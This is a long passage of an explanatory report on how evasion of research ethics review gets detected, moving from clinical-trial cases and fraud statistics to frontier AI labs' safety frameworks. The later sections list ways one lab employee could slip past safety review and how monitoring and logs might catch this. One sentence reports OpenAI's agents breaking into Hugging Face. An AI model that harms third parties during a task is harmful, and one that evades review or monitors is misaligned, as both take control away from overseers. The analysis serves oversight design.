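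Even when inspectors find serious violations, readers of the published research rarely learn of them. Seife searched FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 and identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found significant problems, including false information in 22. Only three of the 78 articles from these trials mentioned the violations, although 59 of the 78 were published at least six months after the inspection ended. Seife also found no corrections or retractions that acknowledged the violations.

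In one of these trials, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function, and the first dose of chemotherapy killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, but none of the articles on the trial mentioned the falsification or the death.

Seife's sample is not representative, because the FDA had blacked out so much of its documents that he could not identify most of the roughly 600 trials they mentioned. The same secrecy makes it hard for editors to act. ProPublica's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that a researcher and a journal editor did not know that anyone had questioned the drug tests run by Cetero, a company that later conceded misconduct.

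### The fictitious device

In January 2008, GAO investigators began the test in which a commercial review board approved an invented device. They gave the device's supposed maker a mailbox as its only premises, forged a medical licence for a fictitious researcher, and described the device as helping women heal after surgery. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that the investigators based the device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn. They had chosen the three boards because the initial paperwork looked light, so the results do not show how often boards in general would fail.

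Coast IRB, a board in Colorado, approved the study by seven votes to none. It asked for simpler language in the consent form and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The board also accepted the application's claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A quick search of the agency's public database would have turned up no such clearance, according to *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz's (2009) testimony to Congress on the investigation.

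The other two boards rejected the plan, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". One board asked for the results of the animal tests that the application mentioned, and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. The investigators lacked the expertise to fake either document.

But none of the three boards questioned the researcher's CV or medical licence. The two careful boards recognised that the plan was dangerous but did not notice that the applicant was fictitious. A forger with real medical knowledge and a more plausible plan might have got past all three.

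GAO also created a fictitious review board and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company asked the board to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. HHS, the federal health department, listed the fake board in its online directory. It then approved the fake device company's formal promise to follow the federal research rules, in which the company named the fake board as its reviewer. Three HHS employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 of these promises a month, and they did not check whether the information was true.

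Department officials replied that anyone who lied at this stage would probably be caught when applying for federal money. Kutz pointed out that a company could use its approval number for other purposes, and staff at one of the boards that rejected the device said the number had made the company look credible. An editor who finds an ethics committee in an official directory therefore knows that someone registered it, but the committee may be incompetent or may not even exist.

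Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. An ordinary audit could easily have missed the weakness that the test exposed, because Coast's minutes recorded a full discussion and a unanimous vote. GAO could tell that the decision was wrong because it had written the application, but this kind of test cannot detect researchers who never apply for review.

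### What a random sample can find

Suppose a university has 1,000 studies under way and 20 of them have no approval. An auditor who checks the ethics committee's files will find none of the 20, even by reading every page, because the files cover only the other 980.

Now suppose the auditor draws 100 studies at random from an independent record that lists all 1,000, and looks for the approval of each. Each unapproved study has a 90% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 20 unapproved studies is about 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, so the auditor has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If one study in ten lacked approval, roughly the proportion in San Diego's literature search, a sample of 20 would give about the same chance.

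If only one of the 1,000 studies is unapproved, however, the auditor has a 10% chance of finding it. Raising that to 95% would mean checking 950 studies. Random audits are therefore good at revealing a widespread problem but poor at catching a lone evader. If the study runs for five years, a separate random draw of 100 each year would give a 41% chance of catching it. The researcher also cannot know in advance which year's sample will include the study, whereas Fiddes could prepare for an audit he knew was coming.

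If 20 of 1,000 studies are unapproved, a sample of 100 will contain only two of them on average. The auditor then has to look for the others, as the German medical association did when it checked the rest of Joachim Boldt's research after one study proved to lack approval.

An audit that finds no unapproved studies gives only modest reassurance. If 28 of the 1,000 studies had no approval, a sample of 100 would still miss all of them about one time in 20. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every unapproved study in the sample. If forged letters or plausible excuses fool the auditor half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the original 20 falls from 88% to about 64%.

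Sampling saves effort when a person has to read each file. If the approvals and the independent record are both electronic, the university can compare all 1,000 entries and ask about every one without a match. An AI lab could do the same with its computing logs. Someone would still have to sort the innocent gaps from the suspicious ones, as Jenson did with Reuben's abstracts.

The harder problem is finding a record that lists every study. Pharmacy records omit surveys, and a list of grants omits work that a researcher pays for privately, as He Jiankui did. Researchers can also hide unapproved work behind an approved project. Halford had permission to test a herpes vaccine on animals, so an auditor who compared his laboratory's purchases with its approvals might have found no discrepancy.

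## Which route catches the most evasion?

Colleagues, readers and auditors have each caught researchers whom the others missed. The table compares 14 of the best-documented cases. Its last column gives the number of years from the first known evasion until the institution, a regulator or the public learned of it.

| Case | Form of evasion | First signal | Confirmation | Years to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
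| Paolo Macchiarini, synthetic windpipes | Presented experiments as treatment | Colleagues who read patients' records | Hospital inquiry, then university | About 3 |
| Hwang Woo-suk, cloned embryos | Used eggs from his own junior staff and denied it | A student's remark to a journal | His own admission after a television report | About 3 |
| Tulsa melanoma vaccine | Lax handling and monitoring of the vaccine | The trial's nurse coordinator | Independent and federal audits | Unclear |
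| Robert Fiddes, drug trials | Enrolled ineligible patients | A former employee | Federal investigators | Unclear |
| Joachim Boldt, surgical fluids | Claimed approvals that did not exist | Readers who doubted his data | State medical association | About 11 |
| Yoshitaka Fujii, anti-nausea drugs | Ran studies without approval | Readers who doubted his data | University | Unclear, but 11 after the first warning |
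| Marseille institute | Reused approvals for other studies | A reader who checked ethics statements | Government inspectors and journals | About 10 |
| Atsunori Kamiya, tumour nerves | Used human specimens without proper approval | An anonymous comment on his statistics | Misconduct investigators | At least 2 |
| Scott Reuben, painkillers | Invented studies that had no approval | A hospital official checking abstracts | Hospital investigation | Several |
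| Werner Bezwoda, breast cancer | Claimed reviews that never took place | A visiting audit team | University, then a second audit | At least 5 |
| Roger Poisson, breast cancer | Enrolled patients the protocol excluded | Trial staff who saw two dates for one patient | Federal research-integrity office | 13 |
| He Jiankui, gene-edited babies | Forged an approval | His own register entry, read by a journalist | Provincial investigators | Under 2 |
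| William Halford, herpes vaccine | Never applied, then moved abroad | His own talk at a university fair | University ethics committee | 5 to 6 |
| Mani Pavuluri, lithium | Broke the approved protocol | Her own report of a patient in hospital | University and federal funder | Up to 4 |

Colleagues or former employees gave the first signal in four cases, readers in four and people checking records in three. In the other three, the researchers themselves disclosed something that led to their exposure. An ethics committee's own review never gave the first signal. (In Tulsa and Marseille, the evidence does not establish that everyone responsible knew they were breaking the rules.)

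Only the Reuben and Marseille cases began when someone noticed a problem with an approval. In most of the others, people first noticed implausible numbers, contradictory records or harm to patients, and the missing or breached approval came out later. A researcher who skips review but runs a careful study, harms nobody and reports honest results would therefore give outsiders little reason to investigate.

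Cases that began with readers generally took longest, often around a decade, because readers have to wait for publication. Where the dates are known, cases that began with colleagues or with the researcher's own disclosure took six years or less. These differences come from only a handful of cases, though, and Poisson's office deceived the trial's own staff for 13 years.

The near-even split between routes doesn't show how often each one works, because these cases are not a random sample. They were chosen to illustrate different routes, and most are famous. Journalists are more likely to write about a surgeon denounced by his colleagues than about an administrator who quietly stops an unapproved survey. The literature search in San Diego alone found 13 publications with no record of submission, almost as many as there are cases in the table.

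Crediting each case to one route also hides how much the routes depend on each other. Boldt's readers needed the state medical association to show that he had no approval, and Macchiarini's colleagues could not get the university to change course until a television documentary aired.

### Evidence from larger samples

Researchers have studied the detection of fraud more systematically than the detection of review evasion. Even collections of research-ethics cases are mostly about false data. *A scoping review of the literature featuring research ethics and research integrity* classified 238 published cases and found fabrication or falsification in 57.7% of them and breaches of laws and regulations, such as missing consent or ethics approval, in 20.2%.

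The evidence closest to research review comes from *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012), which Stroebe, Postmes and Spears wrote after the social psychologist Diederik Stapel was exposed for fraud. They examined how known cases of scientific fraud had come to light, including whether peer review or attempts to repeat experiments had exposed them, and concluded that whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of them. They used cases they could readily find, so their sample has the same bias toward well-publicised cases as the table. Their study is also about scientific fraud rather than evasion of review.

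Studies of business fraud are larger. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits against American companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against large domestic companies and removed those that looked frivolous, such as suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, nearly all settled without an admission of wrongdoing.

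For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to work out who first brought the fraud to light. A research assistant and at least one of the three economists classified each case independently, and a year later the economists classified the cases again without looking at their earlier answers. They looked for whoever started the events that exposed the fraud, which is close to the idea of a first signal. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they therefore credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal and not Sherron Watkins, the insider whom the media called the whistleblower.

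No group dominated. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, 7%. The figure for employees may be too high. The magazine Business Ethics (2010) reported that 64 of the 216 frauds came to light through the companies' own governance and 152 through other sources, including employees. The published percentages add up to about 100% without the 64, so they probably describe only the 152. In that case employees exposed about 26 frauds, or 12% of the total. The figure could also be too low, because some of the journalists and analysts may have had a secret tip from an employee, which Dyck and colleagues could not rule out.

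Tips play a bigger role in the most recent large collection of cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, asks its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15%, and review by managers 13%. Tips have exposed the most cases in every edition since 1996.

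But employees supplied only 55% of the tips, while customers supplied 21% and suppliers 11%, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. That is still a larger share than in the shareholder lawsuits, perhaps because the two studies cover different offenders. In the examiners' study, the typical case cost $104,000, and 41% of the offenders were ordinary employees, whose colleagues can often see what they are doing. The lawsuits mostly concerned what the managers of large companies told investors. A senior professor who runs an unapproved trial is probably more like those managers, because the people who see the work also depend on the professor.

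Neither business study measures evasion of research review. ACFE defines occupational fraud as misusing an employer's resources for personal enrichment, but Halford, for example, refused his participants' money. Theft also creates victims who want to complain and leaves money missing from the accounts, whereas an unapproved experiment may leave its participants grateful and no money missing. Tips and audits may therefore find less evasion than these figures suggest.

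### Do whistleblowers work best?

The case for relying on whistleblowers is that insiders see things nobody else can. Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information raised by 15 percentage points the probability that someone would expose a fraud, because employees learn about it through their normal work, while an outsider has to search. Tips also make other routes more productive, as the FDA's complaint inspections show.

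But a count of known cases cannot show which route works best, because it leaves out the evasions each route could have caught but missed. Suppose colleagues witness 400 evasions and report eight, while auditors examine ten and catch four. Colleagues would account for two-thirds of the known cases, although they reported only 2% of the evasions they saw and auditors caught 40% of those they examined. Cutting audits to rely on colleagues' reports would then be a mistake. The real numbers are unknown, but almost every study has colleagues nearby, while few universities look for unapproved studies. If nobody compares purchasing records with approvals, the count will include no cases caught that way, however well the method might work.

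The share that each route catches can also change quickly. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. A new American auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud in October 2002, but the scandals probably also made them more careful, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. Still, auditors had caught a small share of frauds before then partly because they had little reason to look hard.

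Employees respond to incentives as well. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of recovered government money, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Legal protection alone seems to have achieved less. The same economists found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the scandals, had any effect. Many employees evidently still thought it risky to be identified. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. In 82% of the cases with a named whistleblower, the employee was allegedly fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

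Tips tend to expose fraud later than some other methods do. In ACFE's report, frauds exposed by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, the same as those found by internal audit. Those found by surveillance, automated transaction monitoring or account reconciliation had typically lasted six to eight months. The faster methods may catch simpler frauds, which would make them look faster than they are. But a computer can compare records every night, while a witness usually needs time to become suspicious and then decide whether to speak.

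Whistleblowers are probably the best single source for what happens inside an operating theatre or a laboratory, where there may be no record to check. But the evidence does not show that institutions should rely on them instead of audits. Even in the examiners' data, where tips do best, more than half of the frauds were first detected in some other way.

### How much stays hidden?

Known cases provide no direct evidence about evasions that nobody noticed, which may differ in the ways that kept them hidden. Estimating the share of evasions that go unnoticed requires examining a group of people much more closely than usual, when they were not already under individual suspicion.

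Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used an accidental experiment of this kind. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, also audited about one in five large American companies. When Andersen collapsed, all its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and investors also examined these companies more closely. The economists counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so companies could not have held back because they expected the extra scrutiny.

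Their reasoning uses a basic rule of probability. If *F* means that a company is committing fraud, then

Pr(*F*) = Pr(*F* and caught) / Pr(caught | *F*)

The top of the fraction is the share of companies that commit fraud and get caught, which anyone can count. The bottom is the chance that a company committing fraud gets caught, which is normally unknown. Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 1% of ordinary companies and at 3% of Andersen's former clients. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at least 3% of ordinary companies were committing it, so normal scrutiny caught at most a third of them. The share caught would be lower if the former clients' new auditors also missed some frauds.

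The economists' best estimate for normal times was 33%, close to that example, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Estimates based on different definitions of misconduct ranged from 29% to 52%. The method depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse. Enron was one of those clients, but earlier studies that compared similar companies found that Andersen's clients had not had to correct their accounts more often than others.

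Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test on research review, and the one-third figure does not transfer to it. Large public companies have auditors, analysts and investors looking for problems, while a small clinical study may have only an ethics committee that waits for applications. The share of evasions that get caught could easily be lower than a third.

Anonymous surveys ask researchers what they have done. The best known is *Scientists behaving badly*, by Martinson, Anderson and de Vries (2005). In 2002 they sent questionnaires to thousands of scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), asking whether they had misbehaved in various ways during the previous three years. They received usable answers from 3,247 people, 52% of the mid-career and 43% of the early-career scientists whom the questionnaire reached.

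Only 0.3% of respondents (about ten) admitted ignoring major requirements for research on people, but 7.6% (nearly 250) said they had circumvented minor ones. The rate for minor requirements was 9.0% among mid-career scientists and 6.0% among those early in their careers, who may have had fewer opportunities or been more afraid to admit it. All six university compliance officers who judged how serious each behaviour was thought that circumventing even minor requirements could lead to sanctions.

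The true rates were probably higher. Martinson and colleagues expected people who had broken rules to be less willing to answer and less candid if they did. The percentages also include scientists who had no human subjects and so could not have broken these rules. According to the news site ENN, the respondents included chemists and a smaller number of mathematicians, physicists and engineers.

It is uncertain how much of this was evasion of review. In NIH's *Ethical Ambiguities* (2006), an ethics committee at NIH criticised the survey because the published article did not include the questions or the instructions to respondents. Someone who admitted to circumventing a minor requirement might have changed a questionnaire without telling the review committee, or filed a consent form late. The survey shows that rule-breaking was far more common than the known cases suggest, but it doesn't show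 how many studies lacked a valid approval.

Later surveys have produced a very wide range of answers:

- Bain, Ebuenyi and Noubiap, in *Research and Publication Ethics Knowledge and Practices*, asked health and life scientists around the world whether they had ever run a study on people without prior ethics approval. Of the 264 who replied, about 42% said yes.
- *Knowledge, Attitude and Practice of Research Ethics among Researchers in Nepal* covers 449 people who had applied to the national ethics board. Of these, 372 said they had pursued research only after getting approval, which leaves 17% who did not say so.
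- In *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey of 244 researchers in Ethiopia, 17.2% admitted that they had not obtained proper informed consent.
- Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, received 7,291 replies to 31,206 questionnaires. Between 0.2% and 0.3% of respondents admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

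The 42% figure is the only one that directly measures research without approval, but it is one of the least reliable. Bain and colleagues distributed their questionnaire through online platforms and WhatsApp, so their respondents do not represent researchers in general. The question covered a whole career, not three years. Fewer than a quarter knew an ethics code existed, so many may not have known they needed approval, and some of their studies may not have required it. Still, 83% worked at institutions with an ethics committee, and almost half named bureaucracy as a major obstacle to getting approval, so some of them probably knew about the committee and decided not to wait for it.

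The Nepalese figure has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out researchers who never apply for approval. Everyone in the sample had applied at least once. The Norwegian survey had by far the most respondents, but its low figure is for fraud and plagiarism. A country could have little of either and still have many unapproved studies.

None of these surveys gives a reliable rate, but even the lowest relevant figure suggests that a large share of evasion stays hidden. About ten scientists in one sample of a few thousand admitted ignoring major requirements within a three-year period, whereas the 14 cases in the table come from several countries and more than four decades. Unless those ten scientists were unusually likely to be caught, most serious violations never become public.

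### What each route needs

A colleague can report a missing approval only if she can discover it. If every study displayed an approval number that a nurse or doctoral student could look up, she could check without accusing anyone. She also needs someone safe to tell. ACFE found that whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or other formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, which doesn't help if the supervisor is running the study. Frauds typically lasted 11 months in organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months in those without one. Organisations with these channels may also be better managed in other ways, so the channel may explain only part of the difference.

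Participants can also report evasion, as cheated customers often report fraud in business, but they have to know that they are in a study and what the committee approved. Even then, some may keep quiet, as Halford's volunteers did.

To catch evasion, readers need an approval they can trace, a committee that answers letters and an editor who will contact the author's employer. Editors have not always had instructions for this. When Frank and colleagues reported the Marseille papers in 2023, the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, covered doubts about an approval in a submitted manuscript, but not the discovery, after publication, that many unrelated papers shared an approval number.

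Auditors need an independent record of studies and the freedom to choose which ones to check. They also need the committee's own copy of each approval letter, since a researcher can forge one.

Journalists need documents or a witness, and a story that will interest the public. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose from 13% to 24%, which suggests that reporters concentrate on the biggest cases. They are valuable when an institution protects a famous surgeon, but they are unlikely to investigate an ordinary unapproved survey.

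Evasion takes the least effort to detect when researchers reveal the work themselves, in a talk, a register entry or a report of harm. Someone who hears or reads about it only has to ask which committee approved the study and then check the answer with that committee. Officials at Halford's university missed their chance to do this.

The warning must also reach someone who has the power to stop the work and no stake in its success, like the federal officials in the Tulsa case.

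## What does safety review in an AI lab cover, and where could one employee bypass it?

Frontier AI labs review a model most thoroughly just before its public release. They review training runs, internal use and small changes less consistently, and OpenAI's main published policy does not require staff to submit ordinary experiments for review. An employee might therefore be able to avoid review without forging anything, because work goes ahead unreviewed when nobody recognises that it needs review.

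A lab's safety framework is its published policy stating which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework deals only with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries,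 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles smaller risks through other procedures.

Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to the public needs this review. So does any AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. The company must also review significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

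OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report describes how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper testing before it makes a recommendation.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. An executive who ignored the group would therefore be acting within the rules, unlike a hospital director who overrode an ethics committee. OpenAI's board can reverse the executive's decision, and its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports.

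The framework covers training in less detail. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk before release, it can select a partly trained version for review. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development. OpenAI sets the standard for those safeguards itself, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

This rule became important in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached it, but had not done so when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. By then it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, while some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security. Whether this satisfied the duty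 to halt depends on whether the new controls amounted to the missing standard, which was left to OpenAI to judge. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI has since proposed a much stricter review of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, states that the company should require structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A Chinese news report by Bu (卜), *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the procedure. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the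 chief scientist then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run.

A veto is a stronger check than the advisory group's recommendation, but the reviewers all work for OpenAI. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and the guidelines apply to frontier runs, not to the many smaller experiments that researchers start.

Outsiders can read OpenAI's rules but see little of how the company applies them. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and the reasons for its decision, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to disclose how often executives overrule or bypass the advisory group, or which changes staff judged too small to review. Outsiders also cannot be sure who does the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its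 preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Early versions of the policy also required Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

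Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version is organised around Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers. The policy includes rules for preparing these reports, publishing them with redactions and having outsiders review them.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members are not Anthropic executives, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy. This gives people outside management a way to challenge the company's evidence. They could question a report's reasoning fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to notice an experiment that an employee had kept out of the report.

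Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Before publicly launching a model that reaches one of these levels, staff must complete a safety case review, which is a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that are very good at AI research, because such models could also do damage inside the company.

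According to Google (2026), a panel called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, and products that use the models go through separate launch reviews. A change to a product may therefore be reviewed by different people from those who assessed the model. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the security measures against insiders added in the latest version, but criticises the framework's thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

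Google DeepMind and OpenAI both apply some of their requirements for internal use to "large-scale" deployment, so one researcher trying out a powerful model on one project is unlikely to trigger them. The threshold is sensible for a risk that grows with the number of copies running.

### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but legislators have since made some of them binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A developer may not make materially false statements about whether it is following its framework.

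New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a framework, assess the most serious risks of each covered model, and report the results and any serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

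To meet the Californian and European requirements, OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal use, where the danger is that a model might evade human oversight. OpenAI must reassess the policy at least once a year. If it finds that it has not followed the European code, it must write a plan to correct the failure.

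None of these laws requires an independent committee to approve a model before release, the way the Common Rule requires one to approve federally funded research on people. They mainly hold a company to procedures it wrote itself. More detailed procedures give regulators more to enforce, which may encourage companies to keep them vague.

The duties also fall on the company, not the engineer, so an engineer who skips a step could put the company in breach of its framework without any executive knowing. This gives executives a legal reason to look for bypasses. But regulators would struggle to find one the company missed, because they rely largely on what it reports.

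### Where one employee could get round review

Releasing a flagship model without review would take the cooperation of many people, from the engineers who run the servers to the staff who announce it. A single employee has more freedom with small experiments and changes, where the methods researchers have used to evade ethics committees all have plausible counterparts.

An engineer could bypass review by not submitting an experiment, such as training a model to find software flaws. The computing cluster would normally record who started the job, when, on which model and how many chips it used. Staff who manage the cluster or its budget could notice an unfamiliar job, and teammates might hear about the results. But a computing log doesn't show whether anyone approved the work, and a small job is easy to overlook among thousands. Like the nurse who sees an unapproved injection, a teammate would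 probably assume that someone had obtained approval.

Automated monitoring might not catch an unapproved experiment. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It has since widened the coverage, but the system checks for dangerous behaviour by the model, so an unapproved experiment in which the model behaves safely might not trigger an alert.

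An engineer could avoid safety review by calling a substantial change routine, much as a doctor can avoid an ethics committee by calling an experiment treatment. Under OpenAI's framework, when staff adapt a model that is below the High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have grown significantly. The advisory group settles unclear cases, but only if somebody brings them to the group.

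The rule for small updates requires review if an update makes the model unexpectedly more capable. However, staff may not discover the gain unless they test for it, and they are less likely to run a full set of tests on an update they consider minor. OpenAI's second framework provides for lighter tests at points such as the release of an updated model, which would reduce this problem if staff ran them every time.

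A mislabelled change would usually leave a good record. For models at the High threshold, OpenAI requires staff to document, test and get approval for changes to its systems, and requires more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. A colleague checking the change could see that the description didn't match the code. Evaluators might later find an unexplained jump in test scores, and users might notice that the product behaved differently. Proving evasion would still be difficult, since the engineer could say the change had seemed minor.

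An employee could bypass safety review by relying on a report about one model after further training has produced a significantly different one, much as the Marseille institute cited one approval for hundreds of unrelated studies. Labs do have good reasons to reuse safety work. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, and a new deployment may need no separate review if an existing report already addresses its risks.

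The safety report should identify the version that staff tested, and the deployment records should show which version is running. A release engineer or auditor with access to both could compare them and spot a mismatch, which might take only minutes. Outsiders usually could not make this comparison.

An employee might tell a colleague that "safety has signed off" when no reviewer has seen the project. Joachim Boldt made similar false claims in his papers. If the employee put the claim in writing, the message would be evidence, and the reviewers' records would contain no matching decision. Anyone who contacted the reviewers would quickly discover the lie.

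OpenAI documents its advisory group's decisions, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. A colleague who suspects someone bypassed review can therefore check, at least for work that should have gone to that group. The company limits these summaries for highly sensitive information, so checking may be hardest for the most secret projects.

**An employee could exceed the approved scope.** They might get approval to test a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and later connect it to the internet. They might also expand an approved trial from ten users to a thousand. Ethics committees worried about similar "protocol creep" in the 1990s. In a lab, the expansion would appear in permission changes, network traffic or the number of users.

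Security staff would be most likely to notice a new internet connection. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity, and it expects the responsible teams to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A gradual increase in users would be harder to catch because each step looks normal. Software can flag the increase only if someone has entered the approved limit in a form the software can compare with actual use.

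**An employee could move work outside the lab**, to a rented cloud service, a university or a partner company, much as William Halford took his vaccine trial to St Kitts. The lab's own cluster would then have no record of the job, but there might still be an invoice, a contract, a file transfer or a log at the outside provider. Finance, legal and security staff could each see some of these records. The partner's staff would see the work itself, but might assume that the lab had reviewed it.

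An employee who moved an experiment outside the lab would have difficulty taking the lab's most powerful models. OpenAI encrypts the weights of its unreleased models (the numbers, produced by training, that are needed to run a copy) and uses access controls such as approval by more than one person. Someone working alone on a private account would probably have to use a weaker model that anyone can download. The lab might never learn of that experiment, but it would not involve the lab's own models.

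The first two methods are probably the easiest for one employee because neither requires a false document or an accomplice, and the employee can plausibly claim not to have known that the work needed review.

### How labs differ from hospitals

AI labs keep far more automatic records than hospitals, where staff choose what to write in a patient's chart. A lab's computers can log every job and every change of access. As long as someone else controls those logs, an engineer would find them harder to falsify than Robert Fiddes found his patients' charts.

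That last condition matters because a log is not an independent record if the people it covers can edit it or switch it off. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists an uneditable database of agents' actions only as an example of a possible safeguard. According to Bu, the September 2026 guidelines would require tamper-proof storage of agents' records from reinforcement learning, testing and internal deployment.

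Readers exposed Boldt and Yoshitaka Fujii, but readers of AI research have much less to examine. Labs publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release, but many internal experiments never lead to a publication. No public register lists planned training runs to compare with the results. Outsiders would therefore rarely be able to notice that an experiment lacked approval.

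Most experiments on models also involve no patients, so nothing like the hospital admission in Mani Pavuluri's lithium study would alert the lab. An AI experiment may harm nobody until a model is in wide use or escapes its controls, and the victims may then be strangers to the project. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, for instance, they harmed a company that had not consented to take part. OpenAI treats customer feedback on released products as one way of detecting safety incidents, but customers cannot tell whether a fault came from a reviewed or an unreviewed change.

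Secrecy is also more normal in an AI lab. OpenAI restricts each employee's access to its models to what their job requires, which protects the models from theft and misuse. This restriction also means that fewer colleagues could recognise an unapproved experiment, and it makes an employee who refuses to answer questions look less suspicious, since they can say that the project is confidential.

Finally, AI research moves faster. A clinical study can run for years, whereas a small AI experiment can finish in an afternoon, before the reviewers next meet. Commercial pressure adds to the difficulty, since a delay that sets a professor back a few months may lose a lab its lead over a competitor.

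An AI lab has better means of detecting evasion than a hospital, but fewer people outside the project who might prompt it to look. Its records could show a suspicious experiment on the first day, but they may go unchecked unless checking them is part of someone's job.

### When AI agents run the experiments

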